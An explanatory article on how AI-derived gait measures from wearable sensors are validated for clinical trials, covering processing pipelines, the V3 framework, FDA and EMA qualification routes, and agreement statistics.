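# Validating AI-Derived Digital Biomarkers of Gait Before Clinical Use

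## Gait measures from wearable sensors and what it means to validate them

Clinicians have long judged gait, the way a person walks, by eye, because many diseases alter it. People with Parkinson's disease take shorter steps and lift their feet less, and a stroke often leaves one side of the body moving differently from the other. A digital biomarker of gait is a number that software computes from a body-worn sensor. It may describe the walking itself, such as average speed over a week at home, or indicate something about the underlying disease, such as the estimated probability that the wearer has Parkinson's. Drug companies want such numbers as evidence that a treatment works. *V3+ extends the V3 framework to ensure user-centricity and scalability* (Bakker, Barge and colleagues, 2025) describes a tenfold rise between 2019 and 2024 in sensor-derived measures of all kinds in industry-sponsored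 trials. More than 100 of them served as a primary endpoint, the main result by which a trial succeeds or fails. Validating a measure means showing that it is suitable for that use.

The gait cycle runs from the moment one heel touches the ground until the same heel touches it again (Ortega-Robles, Treviño and colleagues, 2026, *Walking as a Window to the Brain*). Each foot spends about 60% of the cycle on the ground and about 40% in the air. One cycle is one stride, or two steps, and cadence is the number of steps per minute.

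### In the clinic and at home

The established way to measure walking is a timed test. In the six-minute walk test, a patient walks for six minutes in a clinic while a member of staff records the distance. In *Mobilise-D insights to estimate real-world walking speed in multiple conditions*, Kirk, Küderle and colleagues (2024) report average distances of about 349 m and 358 m for two of their patient groups, or just under 1 metre per second. Distances varied widely within the groups, with a standard deviation of 164 m in one and 89 m in the other.

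A test of this sort measures capacity, which is what a person can do under standard conditions, rather than performance, which is what the person does at home on an ordinary day. *Wearable Sensors in Gait Assessment for Parkinson Disease and Stroke* (Neumann, Albites-Sanabria and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction to the World Health Organization's classification of functioning and finds that current practice mostly assesses capacity. A patient may walk briskly down a hospital corridor but hardly leave the house for the rest of the week, and a drug could improve either capacity or performance without changing the other.

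Performance at home also depends on the size of the flat, the weather and whether there is a dog, so it is not simply a truer measure of gait than capacity. In the 2024 study, Kirk and colleagues suspected that most very short walks took place in confined indoor spaces. Walks of over a minute were faster and closer to what laboratories record. A home measure based on long walks is therefore closer to capacity than one based on every walk of the day.

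### From acceleration to a weekly number

A wearable sensor's readings go through many stages of processing before they become a reported gait measure. *Mobgap* (Kirk, Kuederle and colleagues, 2026) presents one such process as open-source software, rebuilt from the work of Mobilise-D, a research consortium that develops walking measures. It needs a single sensor on the lower back, containing an accelerometer and a gyroscope that record acceleration and rotation on three axes each, 100 times a second. A week of continuous wear would yield about 360 million readings, from which the software must derive steps and walking speed.

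The software first identifies the stretches of signal that contain walking. Within each stretch, it finds the initial contacts, the moments when a foot meets the ground, and calculates cadence from the time between them. It also labels each contact as left or right so that it can join steps into strides.

Stride length is harder, because nothing at the waist measures the distance between footfalls. The software infers it. The trunk rises and falls over the supporting leg rather like an upside-down pendulum, so a model can estimate the length of the stride from that vertical movement and the person's height. This is the weakest link in the chain. In everyday conditions Kirk and colleagues found average stride-length errors of about 14% in healthy adults and 23% in people recovering from a hip fracture, against 5% to 7% for cadence. Speed then follows by arithmetic:

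walking speed (m/s) = cadence (steps/min) ÷ 120 × stride length (m)

Walking speed in metres per second is stride length in metres times cadence in steps per minute, divided by 120 to convert steps to strides and minutes to seconds. Someone who takes 100 steps a minute with a stride length of 1.2 m walks at 1.0 m/s. If the model overestimates stride length by a fifth, it also overestimates speed by a fifth.

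Next, the software groups strides into walking bouts, which are uninterrupted stretches of walking. Under the Mobilise-D rules, a stride counts only if it lasts between 0.2 and 3 seconds and covers more than 0.15 m. A bout needs at least two consecutive strides of both feet and ends when a pause exceeds three seconds. The *Consensus based framework for digital mobility monitoring* (2021) sets out the underlying definitions, which clinicians, academics and industry representatives agreed by structured consensus. The definitions exclude backward and sideways walking but include walking with a stick or frame, because some patients would otherwise have no walking to measure.

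Not everyone follows these rules. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 43 reports and found 13 different definitions of a walking bout, while 17 reports gave none. The choice of definition can obscure clinical differences. Among the stroke studies in their review, one that accepted any three steps as a bout counted 535 bouts on average, while two that required about eight seconds of walking counted 126 and 123. The patients also differed, but the definitions alone could be expected to produce a fourfold gap.

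The last stage summarises the bouts. In a sample output from *Mobgap*, 1,029 of the 2,378 recorded bouts last more than ten seconds, 185 last at least thirty seconds and 62 last at least a minute. An average speed for bouts of at least thirty seconds would therefore use only 8% of this person's bouts. Missing wear time also affects the summary. In *Walking into aging* (2025), an analysis of the Italian InCHIANTI study of ageing, researchers kept only days with more than 12 waking hours of wear and required at least three such days. They then aggregated each measure by day and averaged the daily values into one value for the week.

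Two parts of this processing chain use machine learning, the left-right labelling and the stride-length estimate. Most of the rest is conventional signal processing. The trained models depend most on the people in the training data, and Kirk and colleagues advise anyone working with a different kind of patient to collect local data and, where applicable, retrain them. Sensor position also affects accuracy. *Validation of an Algorithmic Pipeline for Wrist-Worn Devices to Estimate Walking Speed* (2026) reports a cadence error of about 10% at the wrist, where arm swing interferes with the signal, compared with 4.1% in the earlier lower-back work. Other systems rely far more on trained models, and the most extreme produce a diagnosis directly from raw acceleration, without calculating stride or cadence.

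### Speeds, events and scores

How far an output can be checked depends on what kind of quantity it is. Walking speed is a physical quantity with a unit, and a better instrument can supply the correct value at any moment. In both Mobilise-D studies, volunteers wore pressure-sensing insoles and extra motion sensors on their feet alongside the device on the belt, and the researchers compared the two systems bout by bout. The 2026 comparison found an average error of 0.10 m/s across 1,984 matched bouts, and readers can judge whether that is accurate enough.

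Freezing of gait, common in later Parkinson's disease, is a sudden inability to step forward despite the intention to walk. A detector records when each episode starts and stops. Researchers usually compare its output with the judgments of a trained rater watching video, and count the episodes the software missed and those it reported falsely. But raters can disagree about whether a hesitant turn was a freeze. *Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)* (Goldsack, Coravos and colleagues, 2020) discusses the same difficulty with tremor, where the comparison is also with a human observer and no clear reference standard exists.

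A learned score, such as a 0.8 probability of Parkinson's disease, is the hardest gait measure to check. No instrument can measure its true value at a given time. Testers can only compare it with a label, usually the diagnosis, and each person has just one label, whereas a speed test provides dozens of bouts per person. Agreement with the label shows that the score separated these patients from these controls, but something in the signal other than the effects of the disease may explain the separation. If the score drops from 0.8 to 0.7 after six months of treatment, the diagnosis is still the same, so it can't be used to determine whether the patient improved.

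Goldsack and colleagues conclude that when no reference standard exists, more clinical evidence is needed, and the algorithm and its clinical meaning have to be checked together. The developer then loses a safeguard. For walking speed, a comparison with the insoles can expose a faulty algorithm before anyone studies how speed relates to health. For a learned score, both are tested at once, and a good result on one can hide a failure on the other.

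### Biomarkers and clinical outcome assessments

Regulators use the word "biomarker" more narrowly than engineers do. *The BEST Resource* (2016), a glossary maintained by the US Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health, defines a biomarker as a characteristic that indicates a normal biological process, a disease process or a response to an exposure or treatment. The definition expressly excludes "an assessment of how a patient feels, functions, or survives", which is called a clinical outcome assessment. Following BEST, OMERACT's *Clinical Outcome Assessment* lists four types of clinical outcome assessment: reports by patients, reports by clinicians, reports by other observers, and performance outcomes such as the six-minute walk test.

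According to the FDA, intended use determines whether a gait measure is a biomarker or a clinical outcome assessment, so the same measure can be either. Stride-to-stride variability is a biomarker if a company measures it in healthy volunteers to find early signs of brain disease. Most gait measures in trials, however, are meant to show that treated patients get around better than untreated ones. These measures assess functioning, so they count as clinical outcome assessments, even when the published paper calls them digital biomarkers. Their developers must show that the measure captures something patients care about as well as something a disease alters. Here, "digital biomarker" covers both categories unless the difference matters.

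### The V3 framework and its extension

Engineers, statisticians and clinicians used "validation" to mean different things. In 2020, Goldsack and colleagues proposed a common three-part scheme called V3.

Verification tests the sensor alone, on the bench, before any patient wears it. For an accelerometer, an engineer mounts the device on a shaking table whose acceleration is known and checks that the readings are accurate, stable over time, and consistent between units. The manufacturer normally does this, often because nobody else has access to the unprocessed data. In 2020 no specific technical standard covered motion sensors, so manufacturers and regulators had to set the acceptance criteria themselves.

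Analytical validation tests the algorithm with human participants. Researchers apply the algorithm to verified data from a stated population and sensor position, then compare its output with a reference measure such as optical motion capture. The result holds for those conditions. For example, Goldsack and colleagues note that a step counter developed on healthy college athletes is unlikely to count correctly for someone with nerve damage in the legs.

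In clinical validation, clinical researchers test whether the measure identifies, measures or predicts a meaningful state of health in a given population and for a given purpose. For example, they might test whether gait speed predicts the onset of dementia in older adults. Even an accurately measured speed may fail this test, and better engineering would not change that.

The three parts provide little evidence of whether patients can manage the device. Bakker and colleagues added usability validation in 2025 and called the result V3+. They define usability as the extent to which users can reach specified goals with ease, efficiency and satisfaction. They describe a Parkinson's study in which tremor data were missing for half the participants because someone had inadvertently switched off a device permission, which stopped the smartwatch from sending data to the study database. The sensor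 and algorithm may both have worked properly. Bakker and colleagues prefer to call such mistakes "use-error" rather than "user-error" because the design is often at fault.

Familiar measures need validation too. *Methods for Analytical Validation of Novel Digital Clinical Measures* (2025) calls a measure novel if nobody could assess it before, or if researchers apply it to a new population, environment or purpose. By that definition, walking speed is a novel measure when it is recorded in a patient's home, even though clinics have timed it for decades.

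### A worked example: walking-bout length in heart disease

FDA's *Key Considerations for the Development and Use of Digitally Derived Measures* (2026) follows one measure, the length of walking bouts in patients with cardiovascular disease, through the whole sequence.

The developer first has to explain why bout length captures these patients' walking ability better than total steps alone. Two people can each take 4,000 steps a day, one on a couple of long walks and the other on a hundred short trips between armchair and kitchen. Heart failure is more likely to produce the second pattern, so bout length might show a limitation that total steps don't.

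The next step is verification, which checks that the accelerometer records acceleration correctly. The FDA also includes verifying any associated AI algorithm in this step, whereas Goldsack and colleagues cover algorithms mainly under analytical validation. The same test may therefore have different names in different documents.

The developer then validates the step count against a reference measure in the target patients. Results from healthy people may not apply if the disease changes how patients step. How much new evidence is needed depends on the measure's role in the trial. The developer must also determine how many minutes of walking give a stable estimate and how missing days affect it.

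A defined algorithm derives walking bouts from the step count, but an accurate step count does not guarantee accurate bout lengths. Suppose the software misses five steps in a row at a turn halfway through a two-minute walk at 100 steps a minute. The step count is wrong by only 2.5%, but the missing steps leave a 3.6-second gap. If the algorithm ends a bout at any gap longer than three seconds, it splits the walk in two and records the longest bout at half its real length. In their 2024 study, Kirk and colleagues found that the lower-back sensor recorded more short bouts than the reference system, often because it failed to detect foot contacts on turns and stairs. Software can also record walking that did not happen, and the FDA mentions a vehicle ride mistaken for a walking bout.

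The sensor must also be usable, which means patients have to understand the instructions and wear it where the trial protocol says. If the device needs calibrating to a person's stride, the developer must validate that procedure too. For use at home, the FDA wants developers to compare readings taken there with readings from the same device in the clinic and explain any difference.

Clinical validation is the final step. The FDA lists several forms of evidence for it. The measure may reflect the patient's, caregiver's or clinician's impression of severity, stay stable when none of them reports a change, distinguish groups whose disease status is known, or change when one of them reports a change. For bout length, the FDA names two forms, separating patients by the severity of their heart disease and tracking changes in walking that patients or clinicians report. Drug trials depend on a measure's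 ability to track change, which separating patients by severity does not guarantee. Bout length could differ clearly between mild and severe disease yet barely change in a patient who has improved, if years of illness have left a habit of short walks.

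## Context of use: how the claimed purpose sets the evidence required

The evidence a measure needs depends on what its developer claims for it. For example, walking bout length could help a company choose participants for a heart-disease trial even if it barely changes when patients improve. Regulators want the claim in writing as a context of use, which states the purpose, population and setting for which the developer says the measure is valid. For drug trials, the FDA lists the elements of this context as the target patients, the study design, the measurement schedule and the feature of the disease that the sensor should capture. "Walking speed reflects health" is too vague to test, but a developer could test "average walking speed over seven days, from a lower-back sensor, as a secondary endpoint in trials of adults with mild Parkinson's disease."

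Developers must also define the meaningful aspect of health and the concept of interest. The meaningful aspect of health is the part of daily life that matters to patients, such as walking to the shops. The concept of interest is what the measure should capture, which may be narrower, such as walking speed. An argument that connects the two for a 75-year-old with heart failure may not hold for a child with a muscle disease. Age, sex and other illnesses can affect both how well the sensor works and how large a change must be to matter.

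### One measure, three purposes

The evidence required to validate daily walking speed in Parkinson's disease can differ widely depending on how the measure is used. A company may include it as an exploratory endpoint, to learn from the results without using them to support approval, or as the primary endpoint of a pivotal trial, which provides the main evidence for approval.

The August 2026 FDA paper describes the evidence expected for both. Four FDA centres compiled it from existing guidance without adding new rules, and they refer developers to that guidance for the details. For an exploratory endpoint, retrospective or bridging evidence may be enough. A developer could run the algorithm on recordings from an earlier study, or compare a new sensor with the one that study used.

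For a pivotal primary endpoint, the FDA expects prospective validation in the target population, with performance thresholds fixed in advance. The developer states the largest acceptable error and recruits patients like those the trial will enrol before taking the measurements. Anyone who picks the threshold afterwards can make an average error, such as the 0.10 m/s in the 2026 Mobilise-D comparison, look good or bad. The paper gives no example for secondary endpoints, and the FDA advises companies to consult the relevant review division early.

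The smaller the effect a trial is designed to detect, the smaller the measurement error must be. *Real-world walking speed as a digital biomarker and outcome measure* (Poleur, Tychon and colleagues, 2026) summarises a six-year study of 88 people with Parkinson's and 111 controls. In walking bouts longer than ten seconds, the patients slowed by 2 cm/s a year and the controls by 1 cm/s. A drug that removed all of the extra decline would therefore leave treated patients only 2 cm/s faster than untreated ones after two years. Averaging over hundreds of bouts largely removes random error, but not error that grows as walking deteriorates, and a drift of 2 cm/s could hide the drug's entire effect. If walking speed were only an exploratory endpoint, the same flaw would do little harm beyond wasting an analysis.

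To diagnose Parkinson's, a neurologist needs to know whether someone has the disease, so the developer has to set a cut-off speed and count how many patients it misses and how many other people it wrongly flags. Sensitivity to change hardly matters for this purpose. The test group should consist of people with symptoms that suggest Parkinson's, because healthy volunteers are too easy to tell apart from patients. In the six-year study, the patients walked more slowly than the controls at every assessment, but hip fractures, heart failure and lung disease also slow people down, so low speed alone cannot identify Parkinson's. Software sold for diagnosis also usually needs authorisation as a medical device.

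### The FDA's proposed test for AI models

When a trained model helps produce a measurement, the FDA also wants evidence about the model. This would apply, for example, if a company wanted to use daily walking speed as the primary endpoint of a pivotal Parkinson's trial and a trained model estimated the stride length. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance, proposes seven steps for establishing a model's credibility, which means evidence-based trust in its performance for a particular context of use.

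The company first defines the question of interest, such as whether the drug slows the loss of walking speed in daily life compared with placebo. Second, it defines the model's context of use. The model's role is to turn the lower-back signal into stride length, from which ordinary software calculates speed. The company must also state whether other evidence will help answer the question, and in this example there is none.

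The third step is to rate model risk, which combines model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is the weight of the model's output relative to other evidence, and decision consequence is the harm that a wrong answer could do. In one of the FDA's examples, a model's output alone determines which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. Both ratings are high, so the risk is high. In another, a model checks how full medicine vials are, but staff also measure a sample from every batch. Decision consequence is still high, but model influence is low, so the risk is medium.

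The gait model would probably rate high on both influence and consequence, since a wrong result could put an ineffective drug on the market or keep an effective one off it. Adding the six-minute walk test as a second primary endpoint would reduce the model's influence but leave the consequence unchanged. If gait speed were an exploratory endpoint, the only decision at stake might be whether to measure it in the next trial, and both ratings would fall.

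The fourth step, the plan, takes the most work. The company describes the model, its training data and the tuning data used to choose between versions. Engineers often call tuning data "validation data", a usage the FDA avoids. The company then sets out how it will test the finished model on independent data, such as recordings from another trial or health system. For stride length, that could mean recording patients from hospitals that supplied no training data as they walk at home in pressure-sensing insoles. The FDA also wants to know the accuracy of the reference method and the confidence interval for every performance figure. If the training data came from clinic corridors, the company must explain why the model should still work in patients' homes.

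In the fifth step, the company carries out the plan, preferably after discussing it with the FDA. In the sixth, the company writes a report that includes any departures from the plan. In the seventh, the company and the FDA decide whether the model is adequate for its context of use.

A model that falls short may still be usable. If the test shows that it overestimates stride length in patients who shuffle, the company could use the walk test as additional evidence, retrain the model with more recordings of these patients, add a control such as software that flags doubtful bouts, or change the modelling method. If none of these is enough, the company would have to narrow the claim to patients with milder disease or give it up.

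The FDA wants stricter criteria for riskier models, but its draft sets no numerical pass mark, so a company cannot learn from the draft how accurate its stride length measurements must be.

The framework also remained a proposal as of August 2026, when the FDA still called it "proposed" and cited the draft. Even a final version would be a recommendation, not a binding rule. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the agency has since lost its commissioner, its chief AI officer and its acting chief information officer. Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft names as a contact, told Bilodeau it was unclear who now leads the FDA's agency-wide work on AI. The acting commissioner says AI remains a top priority. A final version may be harder to find by title because federal agencies now write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (FDA, 2026).

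### Advice, letters of support and opinions

A company can ask regulators to accept a measure for the trials of one drug. The alternative is qualification, a formal opinion that anyone may rely on the measure within a stated context of use. Later companies then do not have to make the case again.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) qualifies measures in stages. *Toward a Regulatory Qualification of Real-World Mobility Performance Biomarkers in Parkinson's Patients* (Viceconti, Hernandez Penna and colleagues, 2020) describes the process from the applicant's side. The developer sends a letter of intent and a briefing document. A working party of experts replies with a list of issues and discusses them with the developer, and the agency's human medicines committee then adopts qualification advice on whether the proposed studies, if they succeed, would be convincing. The EMA may also publish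 a letter of support to encourage the work without endorsing the measure. The developer then carries out the studies and applies for a qualification opinion, which the agency publishes in draft for public comment before the committee adopts it.

EMA's *Scientific advice and protocol assistance* (2026) reports 270 qualification procedures up to February 2026, across all kinds of method. Between 2013 and 2022, applicants proposed accelerometers more often than any other digital device for trial endpoints, according to *Insights from the European Medicines Agency on digital health technology derived endpoints*.

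An EMA qualification opinion can cover a very narrow use. In 2023 the agency qualified the stride velocity 95th centile (SV95C), the speed that only the fastest 5% of a person's strides exceed, as a primary endpoint in Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease. It had accepted SV95C as a secondary endpoint four years earlier. The 2023 opinion covers patients aged four and over who can still walk, in trials designed to show that a drug is superior. Global Genes' *EMA Approves First Digital Outcome Measure as Primary Endpoint in Pivotal Trials* (2023) reports that even in these trials, established secondary endpoints must show results in the same direction.

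The FDA's procedure also begins with a letter of intent. If the agency accepts it, the developer can submit a qualification plan and later the full evidence. Acceptance does not mean the agency has judged that the measure works.

### What the EMA told Mobilise-D

Viceconti and colleagues, writing for the Mobilise-D consortium, saw two ways to present real-world walking to a regulator, one of which was to offer it as an outcome in its own right. Trium, a German company, had tried this at the FDA with daily walking speed in multiple sclerosis. The agency replied that Trium should "ensure the endpoints represent outcomes that are meaningful to patients". The demand is reasonable, although movement researchers had regarded it as self-evident that such endpoints are meaningful. A patient may care more about walking farther than about walking faster, and a drug could improve one without the other.

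Mobilise-D was more cautious and proposed its measures as a supplement to accepted scales. Its first request to EMA, in October 2019, concerned Parkinson's disease. EMA's *Letter of support for Mobilise-D digital mobility outcomes as monitoring biomarkers* (2020) welcomes digital measures as a complement to clinic tests and patients' own reports, but rules them out as a primary endpoint "at this stage". The agency accepted both the plan for checking the sensors and algorithms and the plan for clinical validation.

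The second request, in June 2020, covered chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), multiple sclerosis and recovery from hip fracture, as well as a single measure for all four conditions. Mobilise-D proposed to follow 2,400 patients, 600 per condition, for two years. The EMA called the study an important step but "only exploratory", according to *On the use of wearable sensors as mobility biomarkers* (Viceconti, Tome and colleagues, 2022), which the consortium wrote with a member of the agency's staff. The agency wanted at least one randomised trial in each disease to show that the measures respond to treatment.

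This requirement is demanding, but an observational study cannot easily replace it. Such a study can show that walking slows as a disease progresses, but not that it speeds up again when a treatment works, and a measure that only declines would miss a benefit. If validation succeeded, the EMA was willing to consider the measures as secondary endpoints that could support statements in a drug's product information.

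The agency's experts also found some circularity in the plan. Mobilise-D wanted to test its measures against established scales, many of which assess walking or how patients perceive it. The experts preferred unambiguous events, such as admission to long-term care after a hip fracture. For multiple sclerosis, however, they suggested using the Expanded Disability Status Scale (EDSS) instead of counting falls. Higher EDSS scores depend mainly on walking, as Viceconti and colleagues had noted in 2020, so the EMA's suggestion has the same problem.

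### The first qualified AI tool reads liver biopsies

The EMA and the FDA have both qualified a machine-learned measure, but not one of gait. The measure, AIM-NASH, scores liver biopsies in trials for MASH, a severe form of fatty liver disease. According to Reuters' *EU health regulator clears use of AI tool in fatty liver disease* (2025), its developers trained it on more than 100,000 annotations by 59 pathologists, covering over 5,000 biopsies from nine large trials. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) is dated 27 February 2025 and followed seven weeks of public consultation. The EMA describes it as its first such opinion on an AI-based method. The FDA (2025) qualified AIM-NASH in December, the first time it had qualified an AI drug development tool.

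PathAI (2025), the manufacturer, describes the tool's context of use as helping a single central pathologist score biopsies when patients enter a trial and at later visits. The pathologist reviews both the whole slide and the software's scores, then accepts or rejects the scores. This review reduces what the FDA's draft framework calls the model's influence. The FDA based its decision on studies in which pathologists using the software agreed with an expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did without it, so the tool did not have to outperform a pathologist.

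AIM-NASH is a closer precedent for gait models that measure stride length than for those that estimate the probability of Parkinson's. It scores images that pathologists can see, with a system they already use, and insoles offer a comparable check on stride length. But no neurologist can tell from a week of acceleration data whether a 0.8 probability of Parkinson's is right, so a human reviewer would add little protection. Both agencies called AIM-NASH their first AI tool, so neither can have qualified a learned gait score before it.

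### Real-world walking speed at the regulators

For their 2026 review, Poleur and colleagues searched the literature and the EMA and FDA websites for measures of real-world walking speed that had won or sought regulatory approval. They found one that the EMA had qualified, SV95C, and none that the FDA had. The FDA's site listed four letters of intent, and the agency had accepted three. Two were for the actibelt, a waist-worn sensor, in multiple sclerosis and in sarcopenia (loss of muscle, usually with age), and one was for the ActiMyo device in Duchenne.

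The FDA declined the fourth submission in 2020. MC10, which makes the BioStamp sensor, wanted to measure the gait abnormality specific to Huntington's disease, to detect the disease early and follow its progress. According to Poleur and colleagues, the FDA objected that the proposed gait parameters lacked a clear functional impact. MC10 had sent its letter to the programme for clinical outcome assessments, and a gait abnormality may be an excellent sign of disease without showing whether the patient can still climb stairs. MC10 might have had a better case if it had proposed a biomarker for early detection alone. Poleur and colleagues found no further submission.

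The review gives two different counts of records, 503 in the abstract and 648 in the text. The team excluded 550 of the 648 as outside the scope and 87 as small pilot or proof-of-concept studies. One of the remaining 11 is an opinion article without data, which fits the ten studies reported in the abstract, but the figure of 503 remains unexplained. The review is also inconsistent about the six-year Parkinson's study. According to a table, motor symptoms were linked to speed in bouts of 30 to 60 seconds, but according to the text they were not.

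Two of the five authors have a stake in the measures under review, only partly declared in the paper. Martin Daumer is managing director of Trium, which makes the actibelt. Laurent Servais declares a consultancy or board role with Sysnav, the maker of ActiMyo, and Citeline's *Qualifying Digital Biomarkers 'Much Easier Now' Thanks To EMA Efforts* names him as one of the developers of SV95C. Servais also settled disagreements about which studies to include. This is a reason to be more careful with the review's recommendations and its praise for SV95C, but it casts little doubt on the list of regulatory decisions, which anyone can check on the agencies' websites.

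### One pathway or one per disease

Poleur and colleagues recommend a simpler process. They argue that walking matters in arthritis, in obesity and after surgery, yet developers must validate the same measure from scratch for each condition. The EMA has a single pathway for pain treatments across diseases, and they would like something similar for gait. They also say that Mobilise-D, a €50 million project, has so far failed to deliver a validated measure because covering four conditions made it hard to succeed in any one.

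Some of the evidence carries over from one condition to another. Mobilise-D researchers studied about 2,150 people across the project's four conditions and found no sign that the condition affected how reliable the measures were for a given amount of wear. Wearing the device for more than 12 hours a day for at least three days was enough to make many measures reliable. The EMA also accepted a single technical validation design for all four conditions.

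Accuracy carries over less well. In a 2012 study of 51 people with multiple sclerosis, which Poleur and colleagues cite, an early actibelt algorithm overestimated walking speed, and the error grew with the patient's disability. The algorithm would therefore have understated how much speed a patient lost as they got worse. A later algorithm for the same device came within 0.05 m/s of the reference in older orthopaedic patients, including slow walkers, but that result does not establish how accurate it is in multiple sclerosis.

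The same change in speed can also mean different things in different conditions, so one threshold is unlikely to suit people with multiple sclerosis, Parkinson's disease and hip fracture. In an unpublished study of 74 people with multiple sclerosis, a fall of 0.1 m/s corresponded to about two points on the EDSS, which runs from 0 to 10. In the six-year Parkinson's study, the same fall would take five years at the average rate of decline. People who fracture a hip lose mobility suddenly, and most of the change a trial would measure is recovery.

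The comparison with pain is also weak because pain relief is a benefit in itself, whatever the cause, while a faster walk is a benefit only if patients value it, which is what the FDA asked Trium to show. The case for sharing evidence is therefore strong for the sensor and the wear schedule, weaker for the algorithm, and weakest for what a change means and whether treatment can produce one. The EMA's advice to Mobilise-D follows much the same division. The agency was open to a single measure across the four diseases, provided that several measures performed similarly in all of them. It was willing to use a questionnaire about daily functioning in later life as a common yardstick, but wanted more evidence that the questionnaire works in younger patients, and many people with multiple sclerosis are diagnosed in their twenties and thirties.

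## Analytical validation: whether the algorithm measures walking correctly

Analytical validation compares an algorithm's output with a reference measure of the same walking, in the same units. The comparison is only as reliable as the reference, and every reference measure of walking misses some aspects of gait.

### Reference measures for walking

The usual laboratory reference is optical motion capture. Cameras track reflective markers on the feet and body, and software reconstructs the markers' paths in three dimensions to measure stride length, timing and speed. This works only within the cameras' field of view. An instrumented walkway, a mat with pressure sensors inside, records where and when each foot lands, but only over a few metres and usually in a straight line. Neither method can show how an algorithm performs in a person's home.

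The options outside the laboratory are weaker. *A multi-sensor wearable system for the assessment of diseased gait* (Salis, Bertuletti and colleagues, 2023) reviews them. Video from a body-worn camera pointed at the feet shows when each foot lands but gives no distances, and someone has to label the footage by hand. Satellite positioning can measure distance outdoors, but it is unreliable indoors and too coarse for single strides. Pressure insoles detect ground contact directly but don't measure how far the foot has travelled.

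Salis and colleagues combined several sensors in a system called INDIP, the reference that Mobilise-D used in people's homes. It has two pressure insoles, motion sensors on both feet and the lower back, and two infrared sensors that detect one leg passing the other. They checked it against motion capture in 128 people, including healthy adults and patients with one of five conditions. In structured walking tests, the average speed error was at most 0.02 m/s in every group. When participants acted out daily activities such as setting a table, the error rose to between 0.03 and 0.05 m/s. This simulation took place in a laboratory, so INDIP's accuracy in real homes is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

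The reference system also limits which kinds of walking researchers can test. Angelini, Stanev and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive and robust smartphone-based step detection in multiple sclerosis*, validated an algorithm from the drug company Roche that detects when each foot lands and lifts off. They compared it with motion capture and force plates for treadmill walking, which they call the gold standard, and with foot-worn sensors elsewhere, which they call the silver standard. They excluded every turn of 90 degrees or more because the reference systems did not reliably detect steps there. The study therefore did not test the algorithm on sharp turns, which are hard to avoid indoors.

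### Choosing a reference, or managing without one

*A Hierarchical Framework for Selecting Reference Measures for the Analytical Validation* (Bakker, McClenahan and colleagues, 2025) ranks the types of reference measure. A defining measure, which sets the medical definition of what it measures, ranks highest. Sleep stages, for example, are by definition patterns in recordings of the brain, eyes and muscles. A principal measure ranks second. It also records objective data that others can reanalyse, but it does not set the medical definition. Motion capture fits this description for walking speed. Manual measures, which depend on a trained professional's observation, come next, followed by reports from patients or relatives, such as a diary of falls.

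Researchers should use the highest-ranked reference method available, and cost or convenience rarely justifies a lower one. Bakker and colleagues accept a lower-ranked method only if the better one would expose participants to unjustified risk or does not suit the patients or the intended use.

If no reference exists, the developer can create one, such as a written protocol for rating video, before the validation study begins. If that is impossible, the developer can use anchor measures, which assess something related in different units. A clinician's tremor score from 0 to 4 is an anchor for tremor recorded as acceleration. Researchers can test whether the two rise and fall together, but they cannot calculate an error. Bakker and colleagues want several anchors, because a developer with only one would tune the algorithm to reproduce that scale, including its faults. They concede that comparison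 with anchors is not strictly analytical validation. For a learned score, anchors are usually the only measures available. *Methods for Analytical Validation of Novel Digital Clinical Measures* tests statistical methods for such cases on real datasets. One of these methods, confirmatory factor analysis, estimates whether several imperfect measures reflect one underlying quantity.

A more common problem for gait researchers is that their best reference works only in a laboratory. Bakker and colleagues advise them to start there and add a home study with a weaker reference if the algorithm is likely to perform differently at home. The type of testing needed depends on the reason for the difference. If heat or humidity disturbs the sensor, the developer needs more verification, and if patients put the device on wrongly, more usability testing. But furniture, turns and short walks change how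 the signal relates to speed, so most gait algorithms need a home study.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose a reference measures four walking bouts at 0.60, 0.80, 1.00 and 1.20 m/s, and a device measures the same bouts at 0.70, 0.85, 0.95 and 1.10 m/s. The error in each bout is the device's speed minus the reference speed. Four statistics summarise the agreement.

| Statistic | Formula | Plain reading | Result here |
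|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Mean of the errors | How far the device reads too high or too low on average | 0.00 m/s |
| Mean absolute error | Mean of the errors, ignoring plus and minus signs | The typical size of an error | 0.075 m/s |
| Limits of agreement | Bias ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the errors | The range that should hold about 95% of errors | −0.18 to +0.18 m/s |
| Intraclass correlation (ICC) | Variance between bouts ÷ (variance between bouts + variance between the two systems + residual variance) | The share of all variation that comes from real differences in speed | 0.93 |

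Mean bias alone can mislead, because overestimates cancel underestimates. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is usually rated as poor below 0.5, moderate from 0.5 to 0.75, good from 0.75 to 0.9 and excellent above 0.9, but a device with no mean bias and an excellent ICC can still understate change in a patient. For example, if it overestimates slow walking and underestimates fast walking, it could show a fall from 1.10 to 0.70 m/s when the patient actually slowed from 1.20 to 0.60 m/s, missing a third of the decline.

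The ICC also depends on who takes part. When participants' walking speeds differ more, the variance between bouts is larger, so the ICC is higher for the same size of error. A developer can therefore raise the ICC by recruiting both very slow and very fast walkers.

### Detecting walks and steps

Before an algorithm can measure a walk, it has to find it. Three ratios describe how well it does:

sensitivity = walking detected ÷ all real walking

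specificity = non-walking correctly ignored ÷ all non-walking

positive predictive value = real walking detected ÷ everything labelled as walking

In their 2024 validation of the Mobilise-D lower-back sensor, Kirk and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 0.65, a specificity of 0.99 and a positive predictive value of 0.93 for detecting walking during daily life. The consortium had tuned the software so that nearly everything it labelled as walking was walking, although it missed about a third of walking time. This has a limited effect on average speed, provided the missed walks resemble the detected ones. However, the same output would underestimate minutes walked per day by roughly 30%.

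Specificity looks good in almost any daily-life study because people spend most of the day not walking. *Toward a remote assessment of walking bout and speed* (Atrsaei, Dadashi and Mariani, 2021) reports a median sensitivity of 93.0% and specificity of 96.8% in people with multiple sclerosis at home. In a 1,000-minute recording that included 100 minutes of walking, an algorithm with those figures would find 93 of the walking minutes but also mislabel about 29 of the other 900, so nearly a quarter of the minutes it labelled as walking would be something else.

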